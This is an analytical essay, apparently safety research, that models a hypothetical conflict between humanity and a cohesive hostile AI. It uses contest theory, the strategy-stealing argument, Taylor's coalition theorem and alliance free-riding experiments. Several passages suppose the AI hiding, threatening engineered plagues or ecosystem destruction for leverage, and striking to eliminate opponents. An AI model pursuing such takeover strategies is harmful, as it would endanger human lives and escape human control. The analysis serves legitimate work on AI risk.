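# Estimating How Much Coordination Loss Humanity Can Afford Against a Cohesive AI Adversary

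## The question and the arithmetic of break-even cohesion

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems hostile to human interests gain control of the world, or of enough of it that humans can no longer decide their own future. One route that AI safety researchers discuss is a conflict between humans, who start with most of the world's money, factories, computers and weapons, and an AI that starts with far less. The strategy-stealing argument supports the common intuition that the side with most of the resources should win, because the larger side can roughly keep its share by copying whatever its rival does. Humans may be unable to do this because they do not act as one party. Governments, companies and armies wait for each other, quarrel, leave burdens to their neighbours and sometimes change sides. Many copies of one AI model might have much less trouble coordinating. The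 question is how much of their strength humans can lose to poor coordination before the AI becomes the likelier winner.

Nobody has an accepted estimate. The arithmetic one would need is short, though, and most of it comes from economists who study contests.

Suppose humans hold ten times the AI's resources but are split into twenty equal blocs, so that each bloc has half as much as the AI. If all twenty fight together, they have a ten-to-one advantage. If only two join the fight in time, the sides are even, and if only one does, the AI has a two-to-one advantage.

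The *resource ratio*, R, is the resources humans can use in the conflict divided by those the AI can use, here 10. Farmland and hospitals count towards the world's wealth but add little to a fight over data centres, so R may be much lower than the ratio of human to AI wealth. The number of *parts*, k, is the number of blocs that act separately, here 20. *Cohesion*, c, is the force humans deliver divided by the force they would deliver from the same resources if they acted as one party. If only two of twenty equal blocs join the fight, c is 0.10. The *coordination loss* is the missing share, 1 − c, here 90%. A *cohesive AI adversary* is a hostile AI, or a set of AI copies, that uses all its resources as one party would, so its cohesion is 1.

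### From force to a chance of winning

If the AI's force counts as 1, humans deliver a force of cR. A *contest success function* turns the two sides' efforts into a probability of winning, or into a share of the prize. The most common one goes back to Gordon Tullock, an economist who wanted to model firms lobbying for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied it to wars, strikes and lawsuits as well. It sets the odds of winning equal to the ratio of the two forces, raised to a power:

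p / (1 − p) = (cR)^d

Solving for p, the human chance of winning, gives

p = (cR)^d / ((cR)^d + 1)

The exponent d is called the *decisiveness*, following Hirshleifer's *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). It measures how strongly an advantage in force raises the chance of winning. With d = 1, twice the force gives odds of two to one, or a 67% chance of winning. With d = 3, it gives odds of eight to one, or 89%. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes the exponent as a measure of noise. As d approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference, and as d grows without limit, the side with more force always wins.

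The quantity of interest is *break-even cohesion*, c*, the lowest cohesion at which humans still reach some stated chance of winning. Taking the d-th root of both sides of the odds equation and dividing by R gives

c* = (1/R) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/d)

For R = 10 the formula yields these values:

| Chance of winning | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
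| 99% | out of reach | 0.995 | 0.46 |

The 50% row is the same for every value of d because even odds equal 1, and every root of 1 is 1. Humans can waste nine tenths of their strength and still have even odds, but that leaves a 50% chance that the AI controls the future, which is too high to count as a safety margin. The figure is tempting to quote because it sounds reassuring and doesn't require knowing d.

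If humanity has ten times the AI's resources and decisiveness d is 1, it can tolerate a 90% coordination loss for an even chance of winning, but only a 10% loss for a 90% chance. A 99% chance is impossible because it would require a cohesion of 9.9, and the maximum is 1. Even with perfect cohesion, humanity would win only ten times in eleven. A 90% chance is also low if the conflict happens more than once. The chance of winning ten independent contests is 35% if the chance of winning each is 90%, and 90% if it is 99%.

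High decisiveness favours humans only while their delivered force stays above the AI's. With one bloc out of twenty in the field, c is 0.05, and the human chance of winning is 33% at d = 1 but 11% at d = 3. When decisiveness is high, a human coalition could also lose cohesion for quite a while before anyone saw much difference in its prospects. At d = 3, a fall in cohesion from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of winning only from 99.9% to 99.2%, but a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it from 89% to 50%. The thresholds all merge at 0.10 only in the limit of infinite decisiveness, where anything above an even match guarantees victory.

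Two corrections apply to every number in the table. The first is for the AI's cohesion, since its copies may also fail to act as one. If humans deliver a fraction c_H of their potential and the AI delivers a fraction c_A of its own, the ratio of forces is R × c_H / c_A, so only relative cohesion matters. If the AI delivers half its potential, every entry halves. A 90% chance at d = 1 then needs a human cohesion of 0.45, while a 99% chance would need 4.95, which is still impossible because cohesion can't exceed 1. The second correction is for quality. Jia and colleagues discuss contests in which one side gets more out of the same effort, and they handle this by weighting each side's term. Adjusting R seems simpler here. If the AI gets twice the force from each unit of resources, R falls from 10 to 5 and every entry doubles.

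### When the gap in forces matters as well as the ratio

Under the ratio form, multiplying both sides' forces by a thousand doesn't change either side's chance of winning. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, calls this property homogeneity and lists it among the standard axioms from which economists derive the formula. Real conflicts may not behave this way.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, compares a fight of two against one with fights of 1,001 against 1,000 and 2,000 against 1,000, and asks which of the larger fights gives the stronger side the same chance of winning as the first. Under the ratio form it is 2,000 against 1,000, while under a function of the difference it is 1,001 against 1,000, since the stronger side is again ahead by one. One extra fighter seems to matter much less against a thousand than against one, which is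 a reason to doubt a pure difference rule. But the stronger side may also be more likely to win at 2,000 against 1,000 than at two against one, which the ratio form rules out.

Hirshleifer proposed the difference form as the main alternative. It is a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve familiar from statistics, in the gap between the forces. Write H for the force humans deliver, A for the AI's force and s for the steepness of the curve:

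p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(H − A)))

Since H = cRA, break-even cohesion becomes

c* = (1/R) × (1 + ln(p / (1 − p)) / (sA))

Humans still need a cohesion of 1/R for an even chance, or 0.10 when R = 10. The cohesion they need for a better chance now also depends on A, the absolute size of the AI's force. With the steepness of 0.04 from Hirshleifer's numerical examples and an AI force of 100 units, they need 0.15 for a 90% chance and 0.21 for a 99% chance. If both sides are ten times smaller, R is still 10, but a 90% chance requires 0.65 and a 99% chance is impossible. If both sides are ten times larger, about 0.11 is enough for either chance. Under this form, a small early conflict is more dangerous for humans than a large late one at the same ratio.

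The rule about relative cohesion fails too. With the AI's potential force at 100 units, a human cohesion of 0.2 against a perfectly united AI gives a 98% chance. If both sides are half as cohesive, at 0.1 and 0.5, relative cohesion stays the same but the gap halves, and the chance drops to 88%.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit fights on an open, uniform battlefield, with full information and fighting that never lets up. He expected the difference form to fit conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted, so that a beaten side need not lose everything. A side that delivers nothing is certain to lose under the ratio form if its opponent delivers anything, but under the difference form it still has a chance of winning, about 2% in the example with 100 units. There is some reason to take the difference form seriously for a conflict with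 an AI, because copies of an AI scattered over many servers, and human states far from the fighting, are more like refuges than an open field.

Another way to choose between the ratio and logistic forms is to consider how luck enters the conflict. Jia and colleagues explain that the ratio form follows if chance multiplies each side's effort (given a suitable distribution of luck), and the logistic form follows if chance adds to it. Luck is multiplicative when a software flaw disables a tenth of every army's drones, and additive when a lucky find is worth the same to a small force as to a large one. A conflict with an AI could easily involve both.

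Specialists have not settled on either the ratio form or the difference form. Jia and colleagues call the ratio form the workhorse of the economics of conflict, while *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* treats a model built on the difference as canonical for military conflict. Hwang found no consensus and built a general formula with both as limiting cases. Yu adds a *head start*, a constant that a contestant holds before making any effort, which also makes the scale of the efforts matter. In Yu's example, three contestants each have a head start of 1 and make efforts of 2, 1 and 0. The strongest has a one-half chance of winning, which rises to five ninths if all the efforts double. An AI that began a conflict already inside its opponents' networks would have something like a head start, which would matter less as the forces grew.

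For rough estimates, the ratio form has the practical advantage of requiring only R and d. The difference form requires a common unit for adding up chips, soldiers, money and persuasion, and nobody has one.

### A chance of everything, or a share

Hirshleifer allows p to mean either the probability of winning the whole prize, in an either-or contest, or the share each side takes, when the prize is divisible. Later work uses both meanings. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) treats the function as the expected outcome of combat, with a winner and a loser. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games in which two sides spread forces over several battlefields, defines it as the fraction of the prize that a player receives, and recommends it for markets and cybersecurity, where partial success makes sense.

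The two readings have very different consequences for humans facing an AI. At a cohesion of 0.10 with R = 10, p is one half. On the first reading, humans face even odds of losing everything, possibly including their lives. On the second, they keep half of the future's resources, which might be far more than they have now. Someone who expects resources to be divided can therefore accept a coordination loss that would be reckless if the winner took everything.

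The division after one clash may not last. Hirshleifer (2000) warns that winning makes further wins easier, so one side is likely to end up dominant unless decisiveness is fairly low. Suppose the two sides contest all resources in rounds, split them by the formula, and put everything they hold into the next round. The ratio of human to AI resources after each round is then (cR)^d. At d = 1 and a cohesion of 0.5, it goes from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63, so the AI has the larger share after four rounds. Any steady coordination loss, however small, eventually gives the AI the lead at d = 1. At d = 3, a cohesion of 0.5 is enough for the human share to grow, but a cohesion of 0.2 leaves humans with 89% after one round, 80% after two and 35% after three. The threshold at d = 3 is a cohesion of 0.215, more than twice the one-shot figure for an even split. The rounds are only an illustration, since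 real conflicts leave more room for truces and for growth outside the fight, but they suggest that a good share after the first clash is weak evidence of safety.

### What needs measuring

Putting real numbers into these formulas requires four inputs. The resource ratio and decisiveness appear in the formulas directly. The losses from free-riding and the rule for combining individual efforts determine the size of c.

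*Free-riding* means contributing less because one benefits from others' effort anyway. Its strength depends on each party's *stake*, the value of winning to that party. A bloc that considers only its own interest adds effort until one more unit costs as much as the resulting rise in p is worth to it. It ignores the value of that rise to the other nineteen blocs, so total effort falls short of what a single party would choose. According to Sheremeta's *Behavior in Group Contests* (2015), the shortfall depends on group size, how the winners share the prize, how members' efforts combine, the contest success function, and differences among the members.

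*Effort aggregation* is the rule by which members' efforts combine into group strength. If nine of ten equal blocs contribute fully and the tenth contributes nothing, cohesion is 0.9 when efforts add up (a sum), 1 when only the best effort counts (a best shot), and 0 when the group is only as strong as its weakest member (a weakest link). The blocs behave the same way in all three cases, but with R = 10 and d = 1 their chances of winning are 90%, 91% and 0% respectively.

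Cohesion may also change during the conflict. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. In their model, humans can favour AI systems that have helped them when restoring systems after a failure, which rewards AI lineages for staying helpful. Identifying the helpful systems takes effort, but people who make no effort also benefit. When everyone benefits equally, selection favours people who skip the work. Even when those who do the work gain something extra, the practice survives only if enough others already take part. The model describes reproduction rather than force, so it has no d and yields no break-even cohesion, but it does give a reason to doubt that human cohesion would stay at its initial level.

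The four inputs have no accepted calibration. Jia and colleagues describe the theory of contest functions as mature but the body of estimates as small. Researchers can seldom observe effort, so they substitute troop numbers or casualties, and morale and intelligence have no natural unit. Hwang fitted both forms to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, but those battles were between human armies. The leading formulas are also very hard to distinguish statistically. One survey that Jia and colleagues cite concluded that a decent test between two of them would require an unrealistic amount of data. With R = 10, the cohesion humans need for a 90% chance can be 0.11 on the difference form with large forces or 0.90 on the ratio form with d = 1, and there is not yet enough evidence to choose between those figures.

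## A 99-to-1 split of resources and the strategy-stealing argument

The most optimistic estimate comes from a thought experiment in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines that an unaligned AI, one that does not pursue what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, so R is 99. He asks whether humans can then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving human purposes. They can under one condition, which they could meet without uniting.

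The condition, called the *strategy-stealing assumption*, is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want from the distant future. For example, if the AI gets rich by buying factories, 99 human groups that each have as much money as the AI can buy factories too.

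The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Christiano explained to a commenter that the humans' own AI systems would find a strategy using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used, so nobody has to watch the AI and imitate it. The argument therefore assumes that humans have capable AI systems that work for them. Christiano considers a failure to build such systems the most important way the strategy-stealing assumption could turn out false.

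### Taylor's theorem

The argument that humans can keep their share without uniting is Jessica Taylor's. In the game that Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, defines, n players each choose an action from the same list. An unknown fact about the world, x, may also affect the result. Each player i then receives a share s_i of a prize. No share is negative, and

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n = 1

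The game is *unit-sum* because the players divide a prize whose size they cannot change. It is *symmetric* if swapping any two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else. A coalition is a set of players with a joint policy, which may include random choices they make together.

Taylor's second theorem concerns a coalition with at least (N − 1)/N of the players, where N is a whole number above 1. Whatever policy the other players follow, the coalition has a reply that gives it an expected share of at least (N − 1)/N, for every possible x. Suppose there are 1,000 players, of whom the AI controls 10 and humans 990, so that N is 100. The proof then goes as follows:

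1. Call the AI's joint policy for its ten players π.
2. Divide the human players into 99 blocs of ten.
3. Let each bloc draw its ten actions from π, independently of every other bloc.
4. There are now 100 blocs of ten, counting the AI, and all of them follow π independently. Exchanging a human bloc with the AI makes no difference in a symmetric game, so all 100 blocs have the same expected share, r.
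5. The shares add up to 1, so 100r = 1. The AI expects 1% and humans expect 99%.

If the human players don't divide evenly into blocs, the leftover players can do anything. Their share can't be negative, so 100r is at most 1 and the AI's expected share is still no more than 1%.

The ten players inside each bloc have to coordinate as well as the AI's ten do, but the 99 blocs don't have to coordinate with each other. Taylor points this out in response to a worry about spying. A small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that relied on a secret shared by all 990 human players would be fragile, but the proof only needs secrets to be shared among the ten players in a bloc.

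This demands much less of humans than a world alliance would. The larger national economies each account for more than 1% of world output, so several existing states are big enough to be blocs against an AI with 1%. Against an AI with 10%, only the United States and China would be big enough. In the earlier example with R = 10 and twenty equal blocs, each bloc was half the AI's size, so the blocs would have to work in pairs. The theorem doesn't cover blocs that stay smaller than the AI, which might beat them one by one.

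Humans can still gain by acting as one party. Taylor's first theorem shows that in some symmetric unit-sum games a majority coalition can take almost everything. Suppose 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. If 99 human players secretly agree on a random number, the AI has to guess it, so its expected share is one in 100,000. If each human instead copies the AI's policy independently, the AI's expected share is 1%. Acting separately therefore raises the AI's share a thousandfold but lowers the humans' combined share by less than one percentage point.

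The ratio form of the contest success function behaves similarly. A hundred equal contestants get 1% each at any decisiveness d, so 99 rival human blocs facing one AI would still get 99% between them. At d = 3, a united humanity with 99 times the AI's force (R = 99) would get all but about a millionth, and it would need a cohesion of only 0.05 to get 99%. Splitting into 99 rival blocs therefore does as much damage at that decisiveness as a 95% coordination loss.

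### What a coordination loss costs at 99 to 1

The theorem assumes that every human bloc uses its resources as well as the AI does. If the blocs waste some of their strength, the contest formula gives a rough idea of the cost. At d = 1, and reading p as a share of the prize, humans get 99c / (99c + 1):

| Cohesion | Human share | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
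| 0.1 | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| 0.01 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Halving human cohesion raises the AI's share only from 1% to about 2%. The AI gets the larger share only if humans lose about 99% of their potential strength.

One of Christiano's examples fits the third row. People care about many things besides the long-run future, so they might spend only a tenth of their resources on influencing it. If the AI spends all of its resources on this, he would not be surprised if it ended up with 10% of the influence, even without any quarrels or defections among humans. He expects this to be a one-time gain for the AI, and he thinks a majority might recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers.

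The table is less comforting if p is a chance of winning, because halving cohesion then doubles the chance that humans lose everything. Taylor's theorem allows this because it limits only the AI's expected share, and a guaranteed 1% of the universe has the same expected value as a 1% chance of taking all of it.

Christiano also cares about influence over the very long run, so the cohesion in the table has to describe the whole contest. At d = 1 and a cohesion of 0.5, the AI has the larger share after seven rounds, compared with four when R was 10.

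### When resources don't divide evenly

A majority can lose even a symmetric zero-sum game, as a commenter on Taylor's post found. The commenter had at first thought the second theorem amounted to little more than the seemingly obvious claim that a majority in a symmetric game can't do worse than its size would suggest.

A five-player game shows how. Each player picks red or blue. Everyone on the more popular colour pays 1, and the players on the less popular colour split the money equally. Two players agree to pick one of each. The other three form a majority coalition and may even see the pair's choices first. If all three pick blue, four blue players pay 1 each to the single red player, so the pair gains 3 and the trio loses 3. The trio's best option is to split two and one. Three players then pay 1 each and two receive 1.5 each, so the pair still gains 0.5 and the trio loses 0.5.

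Adding 1 to every player's result and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum game. The trio has 60% of the players but gets 50% of the prize, which is the share Taylor's theorem guarantees to a coalition with more than half but less than two thirds of the players. The commenter concluded that the bound can't be improved, because there are games in which coalitions with almost two thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize.

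If R is the ratio of human to AI resources, the guaranteed human share is ⌊R⌋ / (⌊R⌋ + 1), where ⌊R⌋ is R rounded down to a whole number. The rounding hardly matters when humans are far ahead. With R = 99.9, the guarantee is 99%, against a proportional share of 99.01%. With R = 1.9, it is 50%, against 65.5%. The theorem therefore offers less reassurance as the AI's resources approach humanity's and the threat grows.

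### Whether the human blocs would form

Two members of the losing trio can also do better by betraying the third. If they form a pair and pick one colour each, each pair gains 0.5 and the fifth player loses 1. The three-player majority still loses 0.5 in total, but two of its members now profit. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) found that this problem is general. In symmetric zero-sum games, forming an alliance is a social dilemma, in which what is best for each member separately can leave all of them worse off. Taylor's proof assumes blocs that already exist and follow a joint policy, so it leaves out the difficulty of creating them.

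Christiano lists a version of this problem among eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. AI systems may have values that are easier to write down and compare than human values. They could then agree on an explicit compromise and form a very efficient coalition with 1% of the world's resources, while humans fail to form 99 coalitions like it.

He doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because the damage can't exceed what a large coalition gains in efficiency, and because humans have workable ways to share power. They could hold a lottery for control of their pooled resources, so that one party can act for all. They could divide what a joint project produces and negotiate later about how to use it. They could also let members vote to forbid certain uses, or hand some decisions to a party they trust. He admits that many of these arrangements work much better among people who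 have similar preferences, or who at least trust each other not to do something terrible if they win.

Christiano expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient agreements eventually, since otherwise there would be changes that everyone prefers. In a comment on Christiano's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai replied that this is much the same as assuming that coordination is easy in the long run, and that it could be hard. Dai has a point. A lottery for control of a country's army is easy to describe, but it is difficult to imagine a government entering one. Christiano also worried in the comments that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, which would reduce R as well as cohesion.

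### Threats and destruction

Unlike Taylor's players, real opponents can destroy the prize. Christiano describes a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it has far more to lose. If the majority gives in, the minority's share rises from 1% to 50%, which is as bad for the majority as a 99% coordination loss in the table above. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is, but he can imagine it being a big deal.

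Humans are easier to threaten in this way because their bodies are vulnerable. An AI that cares only about its own goal could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. Humans could threaten the AI's power supply and computers in return, so the AI may not have all the advantage. Christiano worries less about recklessness, where an agent indifferent to the world's survival takes risks that others avoid, because he thinks causing extinction by accident is much harder than causing it on purpose. In a comment on the same post, Lukas Finnveden connected recklessness to group size. He argued that a small group benefits as much as a large one from others' efforts to prevent extinction but has less reason to contribute, so it may gain by leaving the work to them.

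Dai has since built a small game to show that threats can defeat strategy-stealing even when both sides have the same options. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A passes, B gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

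B would press the button, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A can predict that B would press and win 60% of the time, so passing is worth 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once. A loses because it minds ruin more than B does, even though both have the same button with the same odds.

Defenders of the argument reply that once the alignment problem is solved, the resources at stake are nearly fixed for anyone who cares mainly about the long-run future, because most of them are in distant space and a conflict on Earth would hardly change the total. Dai answers that the possibility of war matters even if no war happens, since the more cautious side may concede to avoid it, as A does.

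Dai seems right about the logic, but how much it matters depends on how far the two sides' values differ. In the game, A values a world run by B two thirds as much as one run by A. If A valued B's victory at 1 instead of 2, surrender would be worth less than pressing, so A would press. Humans who expect an AI victory to mean extinction have little reason to surrender outright, but they might still concede a lot to survive.

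### Strategies that humans can't see in time

The reply in Taylor's theorem depends on the AI's policy, so humans need to know something about that policy. Taylor calls this a major problem. The best way to gain resources depends on an agent's starting position, and it isn't obvious how to turn another agent's behavior into a strategy that works from a different position.

Christiano's answer avoids the need for spying, since humans' AI systems would search for good strategies themselves. Dai doubted that this would be enough if those systems relied on their users to judge which resources are worth having. Christiano replied that a user who expected other agents' resources to prove more useful would want their own AI to do what those agents were doing. Still unconvinced, Dai compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is getting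 the better position but be unable to stop it without handing every move to another program that plays only to win. Delegating that much depends heavily on the AI being aligned and on people being willing to do it.

A more basic objection is that an AI could hide and then eliminate its opponents in a single strike, which humans couldn't copy after it had landed. One critic thinks that a group planning such an attack would have a high chance of success with even 0.25% of the world's resources, because current technology strongly favours attackers. The figure is a personal judgement without a supporting calculation, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number. At 0.25%, R is 399, and by the break-even formula humans would need to deliver only 1/399 of their potential for an even chance, but they may deliver less than that if they don't know they have an enemy.

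The usual reply is that the strategy-stealing assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, so humans could strike first with overwhelming force instead of waiting to imitate the AI. But they would have to know that the AI existed and was planning an attack, and hiding is presumably one of the first things it would do. Copying the AI's strategy wouldn't help much either. If all 99 human blocs secretly prepared to eliminate everyone else, they would be preparing to eliminate each other, and under the theorem the survival of any one bloc would count as a human victory.

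Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while looking for the ways it fails. Some readers of his list of possible failures have instead concluded that the assumption is mostly false. Christiano also argues, without relying on copying, that a large human majority can stop a minority from doing something bad.

This may well be the best answer to threats and hidden attacks, but it requires the blocs to act together, which gives up the main attraction of Taylor's theorem. They must share warnings, agree on which AI is dangerous and act before it does. At R = 99, a bloc that tries to stop the AI alone has an even chance of succeeding. Ten blocs together have a 91% chance at d = 1 and a 99.9% chance at d = 3. For a 99% chance at d = 1, all 99 would have to join.

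## Two allies against one opponent: free-riding in theory and in the laboratory

If the 99 blocs have to stop an AI together, each has a reason to free-ride and leave the work to the others. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this problem for military alliances in 1966, and economists have since worked out how much strength an alliance should lose to it. The loss depends mainly on what victory is worth to each member and on how quickly the burden of effort rises. For a hundred blocs facing one AI, the equations give anything from a 1% to a 91% chance of winning. People in laboratory experiments free-ride much less than the equations predict, but those experiments use very small groups.

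### The equilibrium when costs are linear

Suppose N blocs fight one AI. Their efforts add up to H, the AI's effort is A, and decisiveness d is 1, so the human chance of winning is H / (H + A). Victory is worth v to each bloc and V to the AI. One more unit of effort always costs one unit of value, however much a party has already spent. Economists call such costs linear. If each bloc cares only about itself, the ratio of forces follows in three steps:

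1. Another unit of human effort raises the chance of winning by about A / (H + A)². Each bloc adds effort until v × A / (H + A)² = 1.
2. The AI adds effort until V × H / (H + A)² = 1.
3. Both expressions equal 1, so vA = VH, and therefore H / A = v / V.

These efforts form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own effort. The ratio of forces equals the ratio of one bloc's stake to the AI's stake, regardless of the number of blocs. A hundred blocs together exert exactly as much effort as one would alone, because every unit that one bloc adds gives the others a reason to add one less. If each bloc values survival as much as the AI values winning, the odds are even however many blocs there are. The same ratio of forces holds at other values of d, provided d is low enough for such an equilibrium to exist.

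The blocs' chance of winning depends heavily on how much they think is at stake. If every bloc thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the threat is real and discounts its stake accordingly, H / A falls to 0.1 and the chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%. If the blocs disagree about the threat, only the one with the largest stake spends anything.

Allies don't have to divide survival, since one country's survival doesn't use up another's, but they do have to divide control over the resources an AI would otherwise take. If N blocs will split a prize that is worth V to the AI, each bloc's stake is V/N. Then H / A is 1/N, and humans win with probability 1 / (N + 1), which is 1% with 99 blocs. In the previous section, 99 rival blocs that each fought for themselves got 99% between them. The rivals fought harder because each would keep the whole prize if it won, whereas each ally would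 keep only a ninety-ninth of it. The allies save so much effort that they are no worse off than the rivals in money, but that would be little comfort if losing meant extinction.

A single party would count the benefit to all N blocs, so its stake would be Nv and the ratio of forces would be Nv / V. Free-riding divides this ratio by N, which means a relative cohesion of 1/N. Much of the reduction comes from the AI's response. Suppose there are a hundred blocs, and each bloc and the AI have a stake of 100 units. The free-riding blocs spend 25 units in total, and so does the AI. A united humanity would spend 98 and the AI about 1, since more effort would hardly improve its chances. Free-riding therefore cuts human spending to about a quarter and increases the AI's spending about 25 times.

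### When the AI cannot spend more

An AI that starts with a small share of the world's resources may spend everything it has. Suppose the AI and each of the hundred blocs have 1 unit, so the resource ratio R is 100, and victory is worth 100 units to each bloc. The blocs' condition becomes 100 / (H + 1)² = 1, so they spend 9 units between them and have a 90% chance of winning. Another unit would then raise the chance by about one percentage point, which is worth one unit to the bloc that spends it but 100 units to all the blocs together. If they acted as one party, they would spend 99 units and have a 99% chance, so their cohesion is 9/99, or about 0.09.

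Making the blocs richer doesn't help in this example, because they already have 91 units that they choose not to spend. Extra resources help only if the blocs are already spending everything they have. For all of them to do that, each would have to value victory at more than about 10,200 times its own resources, which means being willing to give up everything for an extra hundredth of a percentage point in the chance of winning. A government that expected an AI victory to kill all its citizens might be willing to do this in principle, though it is hard to think of one that has treated a small change in risk this way.

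If the AI's force is fixed and costs A, and victory is worth v to one bloc, free-riding blocs have a 1 − √(A / v) chance of winning, however many there are. That chance is 50% when A is a quarter of v, 90% when A is a hundredth of v, and 99% when A is a ten-thousandth of v.

### Why the cost curve matters

Assuming linear costs makes free-riding look especially harmful. Each unit of effort is assumed to be as costly as the last, so a bloc with a small stake contributes nothing once somebody else has done enough. In reality, the first soldiers or data centres a country diverts are probably the ones it needs least.

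Suppose instead that the cost of effort x is x²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A bloc now stops when the benefit of another unit equals x, its own effort, and the AI stops when the benefit equals A. If the blocs are identical, each spends H/N, and the two conditions are

v × A / (H + A)² = H / N

V × H / (H + A)² = A

Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives H / A = √(N × v / V). With equal stakes and a hundred blocs, each bloc spends a tenth as much as the AI, so together they spend ten times as much as it does. If they acted as one, each would match the AI and H / A would be 100. Relative cohesion is therefore 1/√N, or 0.10 for a hundred blocs, compared with 0.01 when costs are linear.

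The chances of winning for a hundred blocs at d = 1 are as follows:

| Stakes and behaviour | Linear costs | Quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each bloc's stake equals the AI's; blocs free-ride | 50% | 91% |
| Each bloc's stake equals the AI's; blocs act as one | 99% | 99% |
| Blocs split a prize worth the AI's stake; they free-ride | 1% | 50% |
| Blocs split a prize worth the AI's stake; they act as one | 50% | 91% |

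Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray used this kind of reasoning in 2001 to challenge Olson's "group size paradox", the claim that small groups tend to beat large ones because large groups free-ride more. Suppose costs rise with the a-th power of effort. When blocs split a prize worth V, the ratio of forces is

H / A = N^((a − 2) / a)

A bigger alliance is less likely to win if a is below 2 and more likely to win if a is above 2. At a = 2, the quadratic case, size makes no difference. With a = 3, an alliance of a hundred blocs has an 82% chance of winning, even though each bloc gets only a hundredth of the prize. Larger alliances do better still if victory also brings something that members don't have to divide, such as survival.

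A larger alliance can win more often and still waste a larger share of its strength. Relative cohesion is N^(−1/a) whether or not members split the prize, so it falls as N grows for every cost curve. But the alliance's potential strength grows faster than its losses. With quadratic costs and equal stakes, 81 blocs the size of the AI are enough for a 90% chance of winning at d = 1, and nine are enough at d = 2.

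Rising marginal costs seem more realistic for states than constant ones. Spending 1% of national income on defence against an AI would be easy to bear, while spending half would mean giving up things people badly need. But the cost of something governments can buy on a world market, such as computing power, may be close to linear until their purchases push up the price. Cohesion under free-riding may lie between 1/N and 1/√N, or a little above that range if costs rise very steeply.

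### Two students against one

An alliance needs only two members for one to free-ride on the other. In *Brothers in arms* (2013), Ke, Konrad and Morath studied two-member alliances in a laboratory in Munich. According to their 2010 working paper, 240 students each played 12 rounds of one of four versions of a contest.

In the basic version, players A and B were allies against player C, and the prize was 450 tokens, which the experimenters later converted to money. Each player chose an effort between 0 and 250 tokens and paid that amount whether or not they won, so costs were linear. An on-screen wheel of fortune then picked the winning side, with each side's chance equal to its share of total effort (d = 1). If the allies won, each got 225 tokens. Players kept their roles but met different partners and opponents from round to round, and they could not talk to each other.

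Each ally's stake was half the lone player's, so in equilibrium the two allies together should spend half as much as the lone player. That means 50 tokens against 100, which gives the alliance a one-in-three chance of winning. In the second half of the experiment, each ally actually spent about 74 tokens (16.4% of the prize), and the lone player spent 137 (30.5%). The allies' total of 148 tokens was nearly three times the equilibrium amount and made the odds almost even. A pair that acted as one party would have had the same stake as the lone player and should have spent the same amount. The allies spent slightly more than the lone player, so in this sense their cohesion was about 1 rather than the predicted 0.5.

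One common explanation is that people enjoy winning. This would weaken the effect of free-riding, because allies split the money but not the pleasure. But if everyone enjoys winning equally, this can't fully explain the results. The equilibrium conditions imply that the lone player behaved as if victory were worth 1.2 prizes, and each ally as if it were worth 1.3. An ally's share of the money was only half a prize, so the allies acted as if they got about 0.8 of a prize in extra satisfaction, compared with about 0.2 for the lone player. Loyalty to the partner may account for the difference.

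Some allies did free-ride. In the versions where allies split the prize peacefully, about a third later said they had tried to spend less than their partner and benefit from the partner's effort. Others evidently spent enough to make up for it. The students roughly doubled their efforts in a second version with a prize of 900 tokens, so they were not just choosing high numbers for fun.

### Allies who expect to fight over the spoils

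In the third version of the experiment, the winning allies had to compete with each other for the whole prize in a second contest with the same rules. In equilibrium, each would spend 112.5 tokens on this contest for an even chance of winning 450, so beating the lone player is worth only 112.5 tokens to each ally, a quarter of the prize. Together, the allies should spend 18 tokens against the lone player's 72, and their chance of winning should fall from a third to a fifth.

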